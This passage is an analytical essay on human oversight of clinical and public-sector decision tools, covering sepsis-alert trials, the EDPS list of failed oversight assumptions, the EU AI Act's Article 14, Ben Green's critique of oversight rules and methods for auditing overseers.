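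Berger and colleagues point out that society can hold a human expert legally and ethically accountable, but not an algorithm. With their tie-break, at least one person has independently reached every final decision. If a tool clears a mammogram that no one reads, responsibility would have to fall on whoever chose the tool, set its threshold and monitored its errors. That could be fairer than blaming a radiologist for trusting a normal label, but only if someone has agreed to take responsibility beforehand. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI can replace a human reading, after an assessment of the risks and legal implications.

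For some decisions, a person may have a claim to a human judge even if a tool is more accurate. A defendant facing jail may want to dispute the facts or ask for mercy, and needs someone who can listen and change the decision. A woman with a clear mammogram usually has nothing to dispute and mainly wants the result to be right. The claim therefore seems strongest when a decision imposes something on a person who contests it. A court could respect this claim by letting a tool approve uncontested releases while a judge hears every case where someone might be detained.

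Keeping a person in every decision can reduce accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, the best division of cases between people and the AI was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the best result people achieved when they decided every case and saw the AI's exact probability. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated gap would be 3.7 points. A fair hearing could easily be worth that loss of accuracy, but hearings as brief as those in the mid-Atlantic city give defendants little chance to change a judge's mind.

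## Response procedures, authority and legal duties

The fifth premise of the argument for accuracy is that the decision-maker has the authority, time and means to act. A judge with less than five minutes for a bail hearing may have the authority to reject a recommendation but little chance of finding a reason to. Researchers can test this premise by keeping a tool the same and changing who sees its output and what they are supposed to do next.

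### The SCREEN trial

SCREEN, a trial published in *JAMA* in 2025, paired sepsis alerts with a set response procedure in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes the tool, a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The software generated an alert if at least two of the three were abnormal within 12 hours. Staff were then to assess the patient at the bedside and, where appropriate, test lactate, take blood cultures, give fluids and antibiotics, or call for more help.

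The trial's *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* covers 45 wards. All began with masked alerts, which the software recorded but did not show to the treating team. Groups of five wards then switched to visible alerts in random order. The same rule ran throughout, so any difference in results could not be due to a more accurate tool.

The table covers 60,055 admissions. The last column gives adjusted risk ratios for deaths and blood-pressure drugs, and adjusted odds ratios for the rest. Values below 1 favour visible alerts.

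| | Alerts visible | Alerts masked | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Needed drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| Emergency "code blue" call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| Started dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

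The share of patients who died was almost the same with and without visible alerts, so the 15% reduction appears only after adjustment. Adjusting was reasonable because wards switched from masked to visible alerts over time, and patients in the later, visible phase were more likely to have COVID-19 on admission (11.8%, compared with 5.2%) and weakened immune systems. Because these patients were sicker, the alerts could have prevented deaths even though the death rates were similar. But the adjusted result depends on how well a model can estimate what would have happened without the alerts, which is hard in a pandemic, when hospitals were also turning some of the wards into intensive care units.

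The size of the benefit is another reason for caution. The adjusted result implies one death avoided for every 206 admissions. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that 14.6% of patients on wards with visible alerts triggered one. If only those patients could benefit, the alerts prevented about 3.3 deaths per 100 of them. Yet only about 8 more per 100 received fluids within 12 hours than on the masked wards, and about 9 more received new antibiotics at some point in their stay. That would mean one life saved for every two or three extra patients treated, which seems implausibly high. Closer observation, or earlier treatment of patients whom doctors would have treated anyway, might account for part of the effect.

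Some of the harms in the table may have come from how staff responded to the alerts. *C. difficile* often follows antibiotic treatment, and staff on wards with visible alerts gave antibiotics to more of the patients who triggered one. The rise in dialysis and code blue calls is harder to interpret, because sicker patients in the later months could also explain it.

Nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% of the patients who triggered one, and physicians did so for 72%. These rates are high for alert studies, but only 14% of these patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% on the masked wards.

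SCREEN is therefore moderate evidence that even a crude tool can improve care when staff know what to do with its alerts. It can't show that the response matters more than accuracy, because no ward received a better tool. Wards received the alert and the procedure only together, so the trial also can't separate their effects. Another trial, SEPTIC, should help to show who needs to respond. According to Veeva's listing, researchers are randomly assigning patients to have sepsis alerts sent to nobody, the nurse, the prescribing clinician or both.

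### Prompt responses at Johns Hopkins

TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis tool developed at Johns Hopkins, prompts a clinician to confirm each alert. Taj and colleagues studied its use at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. Their analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the tool had flagged. Patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours died less often than the others.

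All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt responses with slow or missing ones. Nobody assigned the responses at random, so the patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly may have differed from the others to begin with. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while another 100 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones. Even if prompt confirmation has no effect, 13.3% of the patients with a prompt response will die, compared with 17.5% of the rest, as if prompt confirmation had cut the death rate by 24%.

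The bias could also go the other way. If clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, prompt confirmation will appear less useful than it is. As with the TRICORDER stethoscope, statistical adjustment can't account for what a doctor noticed but didn't record. A busy ward might also be slow at everything, including confirming alerts.

A study by Escobar and colleagues, which Taj and colleagues also reviewed, avoids comparing fast with slow responders by comparing hospitals that had introduced an early-warning system with hospitals that had not yet done so. It covered 19 hospitals and 43,949 admissions in which a patient's score reached the alert level. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the scores every hour, so bedside staff did not have to do the first check. The risk of death within 30 days of reaching that level was 16% lower where the system was running (95% confidence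 interval 10% to 22%). The hospitals did not adopt the system in random order, so other improvements made at the same time could explain some of the difference.

Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit of such tools seems to depend as much on who receives and acts on the alerts as on how well the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients. That is plausible, but none of the studies they reviewed varied both accuracy and response, so those studies can't show that the two matter equally.

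### Four NHS trusts

The effect of sepsis alerts in England seems to have varied between hospitals. Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, studied four NHS trusts (organisations that each run several hospitals). Two had introduced digital sepsis alerts, and one had introduced a paper screening tool. The fourth, which served as a comparison, had introduced electronic records without a sepsis tool.

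The researchers studied deaths within 30 days among patients with serious infections. They projected each trust's earlier trend forward and compared it with what happened after the tool arrived. All three trusts with a tool had fewer deaths afterwards, but only one still showed a significant fall once the researchers had allowed for earlier trends and differences between patients.

| Trust | Tool | Adjusted odds ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
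|---|---|---|
| A | Paper | 0.93 (0.82 to 1.05) |
| B | Digital, adapted locally | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05) |
| C | Digital, including blood test results | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.91) |

The results for Trusts A and B are compatible with either a modest benefit or none. Both trusts showed signs of a benefit among older patients.

At the fourth trust, the odds of death appeared to rise by 27% after the switch to electronic records. Honeyford and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses. If a change in record-keeping can produce such a rise, it might also produce a fall. Somewhat reassuringly, deaths from bleeding in the upper gut, which a sepsis tool should not affect, did not fall significantly when hospitals introduced the tools.

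Trust C may have done better because its tool used blood results, because of how its staff responded, or because deaths there had been rising beforehand. The numbers alone can't show which explanation is right, so the wider project also interviewed staff. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues) reports that alerts seemed more useful where emergency outreach teams were available day and night, where staff were used to similar technology, and where the alerts did not compete with several other systems. An outreach team gives a ward nurse someone to call who can start treatment, as the fifth premise requires.

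### What an overseer needs

Many laws and policies call for *human oversight*, which means that people monitor a tool and can correct, override or stop it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, examined why this often fails. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists 12 mistaken assumptions:

- About the technology: it will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
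- About people and technology together: automation doesn't influence human judgement; a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it; the person has the authority to decide; people and machines work better in combination; the person has a workable way to override the system; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a tool's faults.
- About people: they know what to do, they are able to do it, and their intentions fit the role.

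The experiments described earlier support several of these warnings, particularly those about explanations and combined performance. EDPS illustrates each assumption with a case of failed oversight. These cases show how failures happen, but not how often. The cases and experiments together suggest that an overseer needs six things.

Someone who has only the information the tool uses has little basis for correcting it. The child-abuse screeners in Allegheny County had heard the call and could open the family's records, which is how they noticed scores that were too low. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had only the recording to check the AI's answer against, and many gave up correct judgements.

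Lack of time can weaken human oversight. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Staff could override it, but the EDPS reports that excessive workloads limited their ability to do so. In the pathology experiment, experts moved their estimates further towards the AI's when they had a ten-second countdown than when they had none.

*Competence.* In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence, and sometimes followed it uncritically. The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system failing, and cites research in which seeing such failures reduced automation bias. General education about AI is probably not enough, since even AI-trained physicians did worse with wrong advice than with sound advice in Qazi's first trial.

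*Authority to refuse.* Some local managers in Poland discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Staff formally had the right to override, but using it could bring them into conflict with their manager. Adam Hart was in a similar position when he refused to give fluids to the dialysis patient. A hospital could adopt a rule that when a nurse refuses to give a treatment, it is paused until a physician has examined the patient.

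*Protection from blame.* EDPS notes that people may not override a tool if they fear the consequences of being wrong. Albright gives a similar explanation for why bail judges followed lenient recommendations. Protection has to cover reasonable decisions both to override the tool and to follow it, because staff who expect blame only for following it will override it too often.

*Feedback on outcomes.* People can't learn which overrides were mistakes unless they find out what happened. The meta-analysis of human-AI experiments found slightly better combined results where people received feedback, although the difference was uncertain. A hospital could send nurses a monthly list of the alerts they rejected, with each patient's eventual diagnosis.

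Of the six items on this list, time and information have some experimental support, while the evidence for authority and protection from blame comes mostly from individual failures and studies of judges. No study described here measured the effect of giving overseers all six.

An overseer who has all six may still pursue the wrong aim. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some of them with recommendations from an AI. Only one version of the AI was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019, had a similar problem. Staff were formally responsible for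 reviewing the notices, but their performance targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many processed notices without a proper check.

Someone also has to be responsible for providing these conditions. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for clinical AI that no one has clearly taken responsibility for monitoring and correcting, even where laws apply. The American Medical Association wants physicians, developers and healthcare organisations each to be accountable for their own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). That division makes sense because some conditions are outside the control of clinicians and developers, such as a nurse's workload or a manager's ban on overrides.

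### The European rule

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties. Its current Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed to allow human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*). The duty falls mainly on *providers*, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it. *Deployers* are the organisations that use it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out what human overseers of high-risk AI systems must be able to do. Providers must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from their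 faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI built into products, but in July 2026 the EU postponed both dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delays at 16 months and 12 months.

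Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but this one requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. People can know about the bias and still show it, so a provider might comply by adding a warning to the manual and a slide to the training course without changing how many wrong outputs overseers accept. A stricter rule could require providers to show in tests that overseers catch a certain share of errors.

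Some causes of automation bias are also outside the provider's control. A provider can design the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each person handles and what happens to staff who disagree with the tool. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not specify how much time is enough or how anyone should check.

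Clearer duties would still be difficult to enforce. Accepting one wrong output doesn't prove bias, so a regulator would need records of how a group of overseers handled many right and wrong outputs, and few organisations keep them. Technical standards accompanying the Act could specify what to record, but providers and deployers would still have a good deal of discretion.

The article also warns about relying too much on a tool but doesn't mention the opposite error, ignoring correct output. A court or hospital that responded by simply encouraging overrides could make its decisions worse, since about nine in ten of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city already did worse than their tool by overriding it.

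### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In his view, people mostly cannot do what the rules require, such as spotting a tool's errors and correcting its biases, but the rules still make a flawed tool look safe. Agencies then adopt tools they could not otherwise justify, and vendors and agencies can blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

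IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, illustrates Green's concern. According to EDPS, it sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments, and its makers relied on oncologists to catch them. Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. EDPS concludes, much as Green does, that oversight should complement proper testing but can't replace it.

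One reply is that imperfect oversight may still be better than none. The Allegheny screeners corrected many faulty scores, and German radiologists found 45 cancers in mammograms that the AI had labelled normal. Green's first step is therefore too strong if it means that people can't correct tools at all. But his second step depends only on people catching fewer errors than the rules assume. If a tool makes 100 serious errors and the overseer catches 30, the oversight is worth having, but people who are told that a human checks every decision won't expect 70 errors to remain.

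Another reply is that a law can require both human oversight and a sound tool, as the AI Act does through separate requirements for accuracy and risk management. This answers the objection in principle, but an agency under pressure to adopt a tool may still treat a human signature as a reason to accept weaker evidence that the tool works.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than letting tools decide alone. An agency would first have to justify using the tool and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, then submit both to democratic review. EDPS describes a related proposal by Johann Laux, which starts from distrust of the overseers. Laux would require written justifications, limited terms for overseers, decisions by more than one person, narrow mandates, the possibility of challenge in court, and published results from tests of how well the oversight performs.

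While such procedures delay a tool, people keep getting the decisions they would get without it. If an agency has to prove that its oversight works before adopting a good tool, it may keep using unaided staff who make more mistakes and face no similar test. It would be fairer to hold the existing process to the same standard and compare the two. Green's objection is most convincing when an agency has little evidence that its tool is accurate and offers human oversight in place of that evidence.

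### Auditing the overseers

Hospitals seem to do little checking of this kind. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies did not report, so the finding does not establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live.

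The simplest figure to audit is how often people agree with a tool, but it is a poor measure of whether they catch its errors. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system were right in 95% of cases, officers who overrode only its errors would correct all of them, while officers who overrode 5% of cases at random would have the same agreement rate but correct almost none.

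An audit therefore needs to measure both the share of wrong outputs that people correct and the share of right outputs that they reject. For both, someone has to establish the right answer without relying on the tool or the original decision. The sample also has to include cases in which the tool sent no alert, because omission errors don't appear in a log of responses to alerts.

An auditor needs roughly 90 wrong outputs to estimate a correction rate near 60% to within about ten percentage points either way. A tool that is 98% accurate produces that many in about 4,500 cases, and someone has to identify them. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, so it takes longer to find out whether people are still checking its output.

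Auditors can speed this up by planting errors. Baggage screeners already use a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and shows immediately whether the screener responded correctly. The EDPS suggests doing the same to keep the overseers of automated decisions alert. An auditor could replace a tool's correct output with a wrong one and record whether the overseer notices.

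Planting errors is riskier in a hospital than in security screening. A fictional weapon delays a screener by a few seconds, but a planted "normal" result on a real scan could leave a cancer untreated if the correction failed to reach the doctor. Planting errors in past cases, mixed into the day's work, would avoid most of that danger. The audit may also overstate how well staff normally catch errors. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and the auditor plants errors in another 2%, staff will meet twice as many errors as usual, which may make them more watchful. That benefit would last only as long as the planting continues. Planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones, or staff will learn to recognise the plants.

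Good correction rates do not guarantee that patients benefit, because the response to a correct prediction can still be late or harmful. An audit should therefore also compare patient outcomes with and without the tool in use. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of the AI devices cleared by the US regulator up to December 2025 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital group introducing a tool gradually could, like the SCREEN hospitals, choose the order of wards at random and run the tool silently on those still waiting. The silent wards would show how the tool performs before anyone acts on it, and comparing them with the active wards over the same months would help separate the effect of the response from other changes in the hospital.
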